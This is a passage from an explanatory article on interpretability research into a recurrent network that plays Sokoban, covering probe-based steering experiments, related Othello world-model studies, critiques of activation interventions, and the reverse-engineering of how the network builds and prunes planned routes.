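Decoded plans could change along with the agent's decisions without influencing them, if some other computation in the network chose the moves. To test whether the plans affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues altered the cell state so that the probes would decode a different plan, then checked whether the agent carried it out.

### Earlier interventions on an Othello network

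Similar experiments began with a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

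The colours of the discs determine which moves are legal, so the model might keep track of them. Li and colleagues found that non-linear probes could read the state of a square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's prediction for that square changed. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth upwards, because a change at one layer doesn't alter all the information about the original board that later layers receive.

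If the model used this representation, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, its predictions for the altered board contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. Without the intervention, the average was 2.68. On another 1,000 positions, where the altered board could never occur in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

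*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler method. Linear probes had failed to read from the model whether discs were black or white, but they worked well when the classes were "mine" (the player to move) and "yours" (the opponent). Adding the vector for a class to the activations at every layer was enough to change the model's representation of the board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when changing a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when erasing a disc. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later concluded that seven language models all learn the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

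Bush and colleagues used vector addition to change the agent's representation of its future plan. An Othello board shows the result of past moves, and the rules determine which moves are legal on an altered board. Sokoban's rules don't determine which moves follow from an altered plan, so the researchers had to design levels in which following that plan would look clearly different from the agent's usual behaviour.

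### What adding a concept vector does

The experimenter multiplies the concept vector for class k by a strength α and adds it to the activations at one position:

g′ = g + αw_k

The probe's logit for any class j was w_j · g, so it becomes

logit_j′ = w_j · (g + αw_k) = logit_j + α(w_j · w_k)

Adding one class's vector can therefore change the logits of all the classes. Suppose there are only three channels, with activations g = (2, 0, 1), and the experimenter wants to change the probe's prediction from LEFT to RIGHT:

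| Class | Vector w | Logit before | w · w_RIGHT | Logit at α = 0.5 | Logit at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | (1, −1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| RIGHT | (−1, 1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| NEVER | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.5, the probe still predicts LEFT. At α = 1, the activations become (1, 1, 2) and the probe predicts RIGHT. In general, class k overtakes class j once

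α(w_k · w_k − w_j · w_k) > logit_j − logit_k

Here that requires α to be above about 0.78. If w_j is much longer than w_k and points in a similar direction, the bracket can be negative, and adding w_k then raises class j's logit more than class k's.

The network applies its weights to the same activations that the probe uses. If the network computes a quantity as u · g, for some weight vector u, then adding αw_k to the activations g changes that quantity by α(u · w_k), even if it has nothing to do with the plan.

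The added vector also fades, because the forget gate shrinks the old memory at every tick. If the gate were 0.8 in every channel, about half of the vector would remain after the three ticks of one move. The network may also recompute the original plan from the board. An experimenter who wants a lasting change may therefore need to repeat the intervention.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

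Bush and colleagues designed two sets of levels in which the agent can choose between a short route and a long one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent walks along either route to the part of the board that holds all the boxes and targets. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent pushes the fourth to a target along either route. The agent normally takes the short route, and the intervention was meant to make it take the long one.

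The intervention has two parts. The short-route part adds the vector for NEVER to the squares on the short route. The directional part adds the vector for a direction to the first square of the long path in Agent-Shortcut levels, or to the square where the box starts in Box-Shortcut levels. The vectors for both parts come from the Agent Approach Direction probe in Agent-Shortcut levels and the Box Push Direction probe in Box-Shortcut levels.

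The diagram below shows a simplified Agent-Shortcut level with one box, before and after marking. On the right, x marks squares that receive the NEVER vector and > marks the square that receives the RIGHT vector.

```
########      ########
#P.....#      #P>....#
#.####.#      #x####.#
#.####.#      #x####.#
#......#      #......#
#.1A...#      #.1A...#
########      ########
```

By the short path, the agent needs five moves to push box 1 onto target A. By the long path, it needs fifteen.

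Bush and colleagues repeated the short-route part at every step of the episode, but stopped the directional part once the agent had stepped onto the marked square or pushed the box off it. They altered one layer at a time, with α = 1. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by taking the long option.

For comparison, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length as the trained ones. The table gives average success rates over five probes of each kind, with standard deviations:

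| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained | 94.6% (±0.5) | 90.1% (±1.9) | 98.8% (±0.0) |
| Agent-Shortcut, random | 33.7% (±32.7) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 27.8% (±37.9) |
| Box-Shortcut, trained | 56.2% (±1.4) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 80.6% (±2.4) |
| Box-Shortcut, random | 31.5% (±13.9) | 30.9% (±25.8) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained vectors did better on average in all six comparisons, but the random vectors' success rates varied widely. At layer 3, the five random probes averaged 27.8% in the Agent-Shortcut levels with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. A strong disturbance on the short path may keep the agent away from it, whatever the disturbance represents. Five random probes are too few to show how often this happens. Vectors for the wrong class would be a stricter control,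 because they correspond to a class the probe was trained to recognize but should not send the agent along the long route.

The small spread among the trained vectors is weak evidence that the effect is reliable, because all five probes were trained on the same data and probably learned nearly the same vectors.

There were 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. Turning a level tests something new, because the network represents the four directions separately and need not process them in the same way. But a design that is easy for some other reason may be easy in all eight orientations. The standard error on a success rate of 80% would be about 3 percentage points if the levels were fully independent, and 8 points if all eight versions of each design always gave the same result. The gap between 72.7% and 80.6% in the Box-Shortcut levels could therefore be partly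 due to the choice of designs.

The decoded plans also changed. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, after four steps the layer-3 probe decodes the short route without the intervention and the long route with it. Adding a vector changes the probe's logits at the marked squares by construction, so only changes at other squares are informative. The long route also crosses squares that the experimenters did not mark. In the level above, they would mark one step of the long path, and the network would have to add the rest of the path. The examples suggest that it does, although Bush and colleagues don't report how often the decoded plan changed this way across all 200 levels.

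The agent is probably harder to redirect in Box-Shortcut levels because it has to do more to follow the long route. In an Agent-Shortcut level, once it avoids the short path, it only has to find the other way round. In a Box-Shortcut level, it has to push a box along the detour, which also means walking to the correct side of the box each time the route changes direction. Each intervention also alters only one layer, so the other two may still represent the original route and help restore it.

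### Blocking one route or pointing to another

Bush and colleagues repeated the experiments with different strengths and with directional vectors on up to three squares of the long route. Success rates were low when the strength α was very small or very large. A weak vector barely changes the represented class, while they think a strong one pushes the activations outside the network's normal range. Adding vectors to more squares raised success rates at low strengths and lowered them at high ones, which fits this explanation because weak vectors reinforce each other and strong ones add to the disruption.

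They also tried leaving out the short-route part and only pointing the agent towards the long option. Success rates fell in both kinds of levels, but much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Bush and colleagues infer that the network uses different mechanisms to plan its own path and the boxes' routes, relying more on avoiding squares marked NEVER for its path and more on extending existing arrows for the boxes.

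A simpler difference between the levels might contribute, which is that a wrong push can be harder to undo than a wrong step. An agent that takes one step along the long path can turn back, which adds only two moves. An agent that pushes a box one square along the long route may have to walk round to the other side to push it back, and sometimes it can't push it back at all. Testing the agent on levels where the first step and the first push are equally easy to undo would separate the two explanations.

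### Replacing thinking time

In the shortcut levels, the intervention made the agent's behaviour worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve the agent's behaviour, using the 200 corridor-trap levels that it never solves without thinking steps. They call these Cutoff levels. In the decoded plans for such levels, the route for the first box changes once the agent's own path has extended back to the corridor entrance.

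If the arrival of the path causes that change, adding the path's last piece directly should have the same effect as thinking time. Bush and colleagues tested this with an Agent-Only intervention, which adds an Agent Approach Direction vector to the target square at the entrance. The vector is for the direction that leads into the corridor. In the first trap level drawn earlier, where box 1 is just left of target A, this would mean adding the vector for RIGHT to target A's square.

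A Box-Only intervention adds a Box Push Direction vector to the square where the first box starts, so that the agent pushes the box out of the way. In the same level, the vector would be DOWN, added to the square of box 1. A third version combines the two interventions. In each case, Bush and colleagues repeated the addition at every tick until the agent moved the box at the entrance, and they counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level without thinking time.

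The interventions let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, but the results differed between layers. At layer 2, Agent-Only was highly successful, while Box-Only did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, Box-Only worked much better than Agent-Only.

Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. A path through the entrance conflicts with leaving a box there. If the experimenter adds the path at layer 2, the network can still detect the conflict and change the box's route. If the experimenter adds it at layer 3, it may be too late for the network to do so. The network seems to make its final update to the box's route at layer 3, which would explain why changing the route directly works there.

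If this account is right, the added path should change the box's route at layer 3 before it changes the agent's behaviour. One could test this by recording the Box Push logits at layer 3 on each tick after an Agent-Only intervention at layer 2. Feedback between layers complicates the account, because a signal added at layer 3 can pass to layer 1 at the next tick and then reach layer 2 if there is enough time before the agent moves.

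Layer 2 also has the highest probe score for Box Push Direction, yet the Box-Only intervention had no useful effect there. A probe's accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to how well intervening there will steer the agent. The failure depends on the situation, because Box Push vectors at layer 2 worked in 72.7% of the Box-Shortcut levels.

The Agent-Only result is the best evidence from these interventions that the network evaluates its plans. The experimenter adds a vector representing a step by the agent, and the agent responds by pushing a box somewhere else, so the vector does more than produce the action it represents. A fairly simple rule could explain this, such as keeping boxes off squares that the agent plans to cross. With such a rule, the network would still use one part of the plan to reject another, but it would not need to predict the outcome of the whole plan.

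### Steering, use and necessity

These experiments can support three different claims about a representation:

- **Steering:** adding the vector changes the agent's behaviour in the expected way.
- **Use:** when nobody intervenes, the agent relies on this representation to choose its moves.
- **Necessity:** the agent could not behave as it does without this representation.

The success rates show that changing the plan can steer the agent, but not that the agent normally uses the plan to choose its actions. Similarly, turning an instructor's second steering wheel changes a car's direction, but the driver may complete a whole journey without anyone touching it. The success rates also don't show that the agent needs the plan, since it might have another way to choose its actions, just as a driver might still be able to steer if one wheel failed.

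Bush and colleagues have some evidence that the agent uses the plan. The vectors come from probes trained to predict the agent's ordinary behaviour, and nobody adjusted them to make the interventions work. In the Cutoff levels, the agent's behaviour also changes in the same way whether the network completes a path itself or the researchers add the last step. It is therefore unlikely that the step affects behaviour only when the researchers add it. Several features of the method still leave room for doubt.

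### Repeated forcing

The NEVER vectors stay on the short route throughout the episode. The network can't permanently remove them, so it might avoid the short route only because the experimenter keeps pushing it away. The vectors would still be steering the agent, but this would be weaker evidence that the network had adopted a new plan.

The directional part is less open to this objection because it stops after the first step or push, and the agent must complete the rest of the long option without it. A stricter test would alter the activations only once, before the first move, and then let the network run normally. If the agent still took the long route, it would have to be carrying the altered plan in its own memory.

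However, an agent that returns to the short route may still be following its plans, because a planner that keeps comparing routes should replace the worse one as soon as the forcing stops. Decoding the plan at every tick would help to interpret the result. If the decoded plan switched from the long route to the short one and the agent then took the short route, its behaviour would have followed the plan both times. If the decoded plan stayed on the long route while the agent took the short one, the agent would not be following it.

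### Activations outside their normal range

The network learned to process the kinds of activations that occur in its own games, and an intervention may create combinations that never occur there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common techniques create such combinations, even when the interventions have the expected effect on behaviour.

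Copying activations from real inputs can still take a network outside its natural range. Suppose a network has two activations, and real inputs always produce pairs within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing eventually leaves the natural range for nearly every shape the range could have.

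Leaving the range can be harmless. If W is the matrix that reads the activations h and v is a direction that it ignores, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received anyway. Grant and colleagues call other cases "pernicious", because unusual activations can switch on pathways that the network doesn't use on normal inputs. The agent might then take the long route for a reason that has nothing to do with its usual way of choosing a route.

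In Sokoban, the experimenter could first find squares where the probe confidently predicts RIGHT without any intervention, and check whether the altered activations resemble the activations there. The experimenter could then choose α so that the logits match those of these natural examples. If the intervention worked only at values of α higher than this, it would be poor evidence that the network normally uses the representation. But Liu and Chen (2026) showed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that resemblance does not guarantee that the network is using its normal mechanism.

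Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active when an intervention produced unusual activity. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. Two standard measures of distance from natural activations did not help identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If anything, interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations.

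Their own test limits each later unit in the network to the range of values it takes on natural inputs that lead to the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their ranges. It was much less reliable, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

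A similar test on the Sokoban agent could, for instance, add the concept vector at layer 1 and limit the activations of layers 2 and 3 to values recorded in ordinary episodes. If the agent still took the long route, the effect would not depend on extreme values of individual activations in those layers, though it could still depend on unusual combinations of activations.

### A vector can work through the wrong pathway

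The hidden pathways that Liu and Chen built follow up a more specific objection. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can appear to hold a piece of information and control the output even though the network never uses that direction to control it. They studied activation patching along a single direction v, where the experimenter replaces the amount of v in one input's activations with the amount from another input:

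patched = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B)v

Here act_A and act_B are the activations for the two inputs, and v has length 1. A misleading direction can arise by combining two others:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the rest of the network. Changing the activation along the dormant direction can change the output, but this activation is the same for both inputs, so it normally doesn't help distinguish them.

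Suppose there are two activations. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, and nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 for both, but the output would change if it became 1. Then act_A = (1, 0), act_B = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching from A into B gives

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, so the output changes. Before the intervention, the difference between A and B had no effect on the output, but someone who saw only this result might conclude that the network uses v to distinguish them.

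Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models and argue that they are probably common there. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect on the output. In one case, the same method found a direction that the model does use, which they confirmed by tracing how other parts of the model write and read the information.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad because it can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Liu and Chen's results on unmodified models suggest that the risk varies. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions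 depended on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of search on a grammar task, in which Liu and Chen excluded the direction the model was known to use.

The problem seems less likely for the Sokoban vectors. Distributed alignment search rewards any direction that changes the output, so it can find directions that work through dormant pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the "he" or "she" task in models with hidden pathways that affected individual units, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to predict labels. A direction that hardly varies in normal play helps little with that, so training is unlikely to add it to a probe.

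But a probe may well include disconnected directions, since they may predict the label well. The useful part of a concept vector could therefore be small, and some of the vector's effect could come from directions that the network normally uses for something else. This might explain why vectors from accurate probes still fail at some layers.

Activation patching between two closely matched Sokoban levels would provide a check. Suppose a distant wall makes the agent plan to push a box right in one level and down in the other. The experimenter could copy all 32 activations at the box's square from the first level to the second, without choosing a direction in activation space. If the agent then pushed the box right in the second level, this would show that activations the network itself had produced at that square affect its choice. Adding only the part of the difference between the two levels'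 activations that lies along the concept vector, and then only the remainder, would show which part was responsible.

### Does the agent need the plan?

Adding information can't show that the agent needs the information it already has. That takes an ablation, which for a single concept vector could be

g′ = g − ((w_k · g) / (w_k · w_k)) w_k

This removes the part of g that lies along w_k, so w_k · g′ = 0. The experimenter would do the same for all the classes of a concept, at every square and tick, and count how many levels the agent still solves.

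An ablation also needs controls. Five vectors can span five of the 32 dimensions at each position, and removing that much of the memory might harm the agent regardless of what the vectors represent. Removing five random directions instead would show how much of the damage is specific to the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues later ablated individual channels of the other DRC(3,3).

If the agent kept solving levels, the result would also be inconclusive, because all three layers represent the plan and an ablation in one may leave usable copies in the others. Makelov and colleagues mention a related problem in language models, where normally inactive components take over when an experimenter removes the usual one. The experimenter would have to ablate the plan in all three layers, and should then use new non-linear probes to confirm that the information is gone.

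The answer may also vary between situations, as it appears to in Othello. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The model can't have needed the complete, correct board to produce those moves. Yet changing the board representation in the second half of the game still changed its predictions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. They suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that work near the end of the game.

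The Sokoban agent might likewise need its plan only some of the time. A learned reaction could be enough to push a box onto the target beside it, while a level with a corridor trap would require the plan. Ablating the plan would then reduce performance only slightly on easy levels, but much more on levels where an early push can block a later one. Averaging over all levels would hide this difference.

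## How does the network build the plan?

Probes can find a plan in a network's activations, and interventions can show that changing the plan changes the agent's moves, but neither shows how the network forms the plan. To find out how, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of the second DRC(3,3) network, the one that walks in loops to gain time. This network receives a small colour image, with one pixel per square, rather than symbols. Its boards are 10×10, but the outer ring is always wall, so it plays on an 8×8 area, as Bush and colleagues' agent does.

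The network is small by current standards. The talk slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, give its size as 1.28 million parameters, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small, an early language model.

### Path channels

The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the study, describe how they inspected every channel by hand and sorted the channels into seven groups:

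| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will later move from this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will later move from this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on the agent's square |
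| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on every square |
| Entity | 8 | A target or, in some channels, a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other four make up the 37 non-path channels. A box-movement channel holds much the same information as one class of Box Push Direction. For example, a "down" channel is active on the squares from which a box will move down. Each direction has several such channels. Up has the fewest, with three, and down and right have the most, with six each. Some channels mark a planned move with a negative activation, but the descriptions below treat them all as positive.

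In 71 of the 96 channels, the activation that best matches a square is one or two positions away from it, and the shift differs between channels. A 1×1 probe reads all its activations from a single position, so in this network it mixes information about neighbouring squares. If Bush and colleagues' network has similar shifts, they could help explain why 3×3 probes did noticeably better than 1×1 probes at its first and third layers.

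To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the moves the agent later made. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66.4% with the real activations, compared with 20.8% when they used the board alone. For entity channels, adding the future moves only raised the correlation from 70.7% to 76.7%. We would expect these results if box-movement channels store plans and entity channels store positions.

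### Two boxes crossing the same square

Some path channels are short-term and others long-term. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each channel predicts future moves using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the channel is more active in a randomly chosen case where the move will happen than in one where it won't. Guessing gives 50%. Short-term box channels score above 95% for moves up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term channels do well from about ten to fifty steps ahead.

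The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when routes cross. Suppose one box will pass through a square going right, and another will later pass through the same square going down. Box Push Direction labels the square RIGHT until the first box has passed, so a probe trained on that label cannot show the second push. The network stores both pushes, with RIGHT in a short-term channel and DOWN in a long-term one.

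Until the first box has gone right, the short-term RIGHT channel adds a large negative number to a gate of the short-term DOWN channel, which keeps the gate closed. The push to the right removes the activation from the short-term RIGHT channel, so the gate opens and the long-term DOWN activation moves into the short-term DOWN channel.

This partly solves a problem with maps of square-level concepts, which don't record the order of events. The network can track which of two moves on the same square comes first, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it orders moves on different squares. The agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, then part of its plan for another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking.

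### Does the network need these channels?

A planning agent should do worse if it loses the plan it has built up. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous board with an empty memory and copied the resulting activations into a chosen group of channels. Those channels kept whatever the network can work out in one step, but lost anything it had worked out earlier in the episode. On medium-difficulty levels, the solve rate fell by the following amounts:

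| Channels that lost their earlier memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 non-path channels | 10.5% |

The second row controls for the number of channels. Affecting 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as affecting 37 non-path channels. Adding concept vectors can't provide this kind of evidence for necessity. However, the network could still make a new plan at every step, so the experiment shows that it needs the results of earlier planning but doesn't show how it would perform without any plan. The 10.5% fall shows that the non-path channels also hold some useful memory.

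Taufeeque and colleagues also tested where their network keeps its memory. Each layer passes on both its cell state and its output, h. When they replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels. Their network therefore seems to carry most of its memory in h, whereas Bush and colleagues probed and altered the cell state in theirs. The cell state and h look very similar in Taufeeque and colleagues' network, so probes would probably find the plan in either.

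### Changing the next move through channels and probes

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. They collected 10,000 moves and counted how often each kind of change worked. They compared the results with those for the probes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*:

| What the experimenters used | Success rate |
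|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% (±0.2) |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% (±0.4) |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% (±1.9) |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% (±2.1) |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% (±2.1) |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% (±0.7) |

The high scores at the top are unsurprising, because the output stage reads the next action from the pooled next-action channels. Changing these channels is almost the same as changing the answer directly.

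The channels did only slightly better than the probe for box movement, and the margins of error overlap. The difference is much larger for agent movement. A probe finds the combination of activations that best predicts a label, which is not necessarily the one that most affects behaviour.

Both scores for agent movement are low partly because Taufeeque and colleagues included pushes in the 10,000 moves they tested, and the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Scoring only the other moves would show how well the channels control the agent's walking. These scores also concern only single actions. Bush and colleagues set a harder test by requiring their agent to follow an entire longer route.

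### How routes start, grow and stop

The network computes its channels from one another using kernels, small grids of weights that a convolution applies at every square. For example, a kernel can make a channel active on a square whenever another channel is active on the square to its left. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that carry out each stage of building a route.

The network starts its plan with kernels that process the image and mark the first pieces of a route next to boxes and targets. These kernels can respond to objects up to four squares away. In a DOWN channel, they activate squares below a box, where the box could go, and squares above a target, from which a box could arrive.

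One kind of kernel extends a route in a straight line by copying activation to the next square in the channel's direction. Another copies it to the previous square, so that a route can grow backward from a target. Together, these kernels explain why the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded grew from both ends. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route change direction. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a route usually turns only where it can't continue straight.

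On their own, the kernels would extend routes past targets and through walls. The image and the entity channels cancel this extension by adding negative values at targets and walls.

**Competing.** If two directions are active on the same square, each reduces the other's activation, and the stronger one soon dominates. This happens only among short-term channels, so the long-term channels can hold plans for later moves without interference.

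Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition in a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within the agent's first few steps the DOWN activation on the box's square became slightly stronger and shut off the other route. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

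The network then turns the boxes' routes into moves for the agent. Agent-movement channels copy each box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box when it pushes. They have their own extension kernels, which find paths from the agent to the boxes. The grid next action channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and the pooled next action channels spread that move over the whole board for the output stage to read. This is close to what Bush and colleagues had inferred from the mistakes in their decoded plans.

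### A route worked out by hand

The following level has one box and one target. Inside the outer wall, the columns are a to f and the rows are 1 to 4.

```
########
#P.....#
#.1....#
##.##..#
#####A.#
########
```

Box 1 is on b2 and target A is on e4. The player can solve the level by pushing the box right to e2 and then down to the target. Pushing it down first would trap it on b3.

The example uses only a RIGHT and a DOWN channel, and each pass extends a route by one square.

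1. **Start:** The box activates both RIGHT and DOWN on b2. The target activates DOWN on e3, because a push down from there would put a box on the target.
2. **First pass:** RIGHT extends to c2, and DOWN extends to b3. From the target, DOWN extends backward to e2.
3. **Second pass:** RIGHT extends to d2. A turn kernel also activates RIGHT on d2, because a push to the right from there would put the box on e2, where the downward part of the route begins. The two pieces now form a complete route. Meanwhile, DOWN can't extend to b4, because that square is a wall and has a negative value.

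The map on the left shows the plan at this point, with + where both RIGHT and DOWN are active. The map on the right shows it after the network has removed the failed branch.

```
########      ########
#......#      #......#
#.+>>v.#      #.>>>v.#
##v##v.#      ##.##v.#
#####A.#      #####A.#
########      ########
```

To remove the branch, the network uses the same kernels that extend routes. A kernel that copies positive values backward also copies negative ones. Suppose that half of any change on a square passes to the previous square in the next pass, and that each direction finally loses 0.6 times the other's activation. With these made-up weights, the values would be:

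| Pass | DOWN on b4 (wall) | DOWN on b3 | DOWN on b2 | RIGHT on b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 (competition) | −2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The drop of 2 at the wall lowers the 0.8 on b3 by 1, and this drop of 1 lowers the value on b2 by 0.5. RIGHT is then stronger than DOWN on the box's square and suppresses it. In the real network, all these processes run at the same time, and the network must also suppress stray extensions, such as DOWN spreading backward from e2 to e1.

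### Backtracking in the network

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the same process in a 20×20 level. A route grew backward from the target and reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. Because the straight kernels are stronger, it went straight, turned at the next wall and then ran into another wall. A negative value spread back along the route and weakened it. The other branch at the junction then became active and joined the route growing from the box. The blocked route was still visible at the agent's fifth step, and the correct one was complete by the ninth step, twelve ticks later.

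The experimenters then changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones of the same size. The network now kept the route and drew it straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this intervention on 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a plan suddenly lost more than half its activation after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones, so negative values often cause a planned route to fade. They expected the lower figure for short-term channels, where negative values also come from competition and from rules that avoid traps. Because they selected cases where a negative value came first, the figures don't measure how often the network backtracks in ordinary play.

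*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network that used a simpler form of this method. The network started with negative values at dead ends and worked inward. A junction became negative if every branch leading into it was negative, and positive if any branch was positive. In a maze without loops, only the path between the two goals remains. Sokoban boards have open areas and loops, where several good routes can remain, so the Sokoban network also needs a way to choose between them.

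### Is pruning a form of evaluation?

Bush and colleagues' second condition for planning requires an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The most direct evidence for this is pruning, in which the network extends a route into an obstacle and then drops the route. Reversing the negative value at the obstacle prevents the network from dropping it. Pruning also sends a signal back along the route, which would be unnecessary if the network used a rule that recognised bad positions from nearby walls.

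However, the network evaluates very little this way. In the hand-worked level, the player has to stand on e1 to push the box down from e2. If e1 were a wall, the route would be impossible, but the steps above would still produce it because they follow only the box. Bush and colleagues' agent dropped a route that failed because the player couldn't get behind the box. Extension and pruning at walls can't explain that case unless the network also has a mechanism that turns such squares negative.

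Pruning also doesn't measure how good a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They put most of both routes into the network's memory, leaving two squares of each to complete. The network completed both routes but chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. When they left three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter route to complete, the network chose the shorter route.

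So the network settles on whichever route connects first and most strongly. In normal play this is usually the shorter one, since a short route takes less time to build. The path channels do not track a route's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The advantage of connecting first could also explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes kept a longer route after they removed a wall. If competition had already suppressed the alternatives, a new shortcut might never have developed.

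Taufeeque and colleagues have described this mechanism in different ways. *Interpreting learned search* compares the path activations to a value function because they determine which routes survive. In their slides, they call the activations "sort of a value function", while the abstract of the 2026 paper leaves out the term and describes a "planning-like algorithm". The more cautious wording fits the longer-route experiment better. An ordinary value function would estimate the return from each route, so with a penalty for every step it would give the shorter route a higher value.

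This also helps explain why the group found no separate representation of each plan's value in 2024. The later study suggests that the strength of a route partly serves as its value, so there may have been no separate value to find. The researchers also suspect that the value head estimates the return roughly by counting active squares in the path channels. A linear probe on a whole layer can do the same count, which would fit the 2024 finding that such probes predicted the network's value estimate almost perfectly.

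In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises. They take optimising to mean picking the best of many plans by some criterion. Whether the network fits this definition depends on what counts as a criterion. The network represents several routes at once and removes those that are blocked, but its choice among the rest depends on which one connects first and how strongly. It has no explicit measure of quality that an observer could read off and compare with the reward.

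### Scaling the kernels for larger boards

An accurate account of the mechanism should predict where the mechanism fails. Activation fades as a route gets longer, and after 10 to 15 squares it is too weak to extend the route. This hardly matters on the boards the network trained on, but it should cause failures on larger ones.

Suppose a route keeps 90% of its activation with each square. After 15 squares, about 21% (0.9^15) would be left. If the experimenter multiplied the weights by 1.2, each square would have 1.08 times the activation of the one before, so the activation would grow along the route instead of fading. The network's gates would limit this growth.

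Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the layers' outputs by 1.2. On a zigzag level that can be made any size, the original network solved sizes only up to 15×15, while the altered one solved sizes up to 25×25. The altered network also solved a 40×40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking, which the original did not solve. But with a factor of 1.4, the plan for this level got stuck in a loop. Kernels that are too strong may keep a bad route active when the network should drop it.

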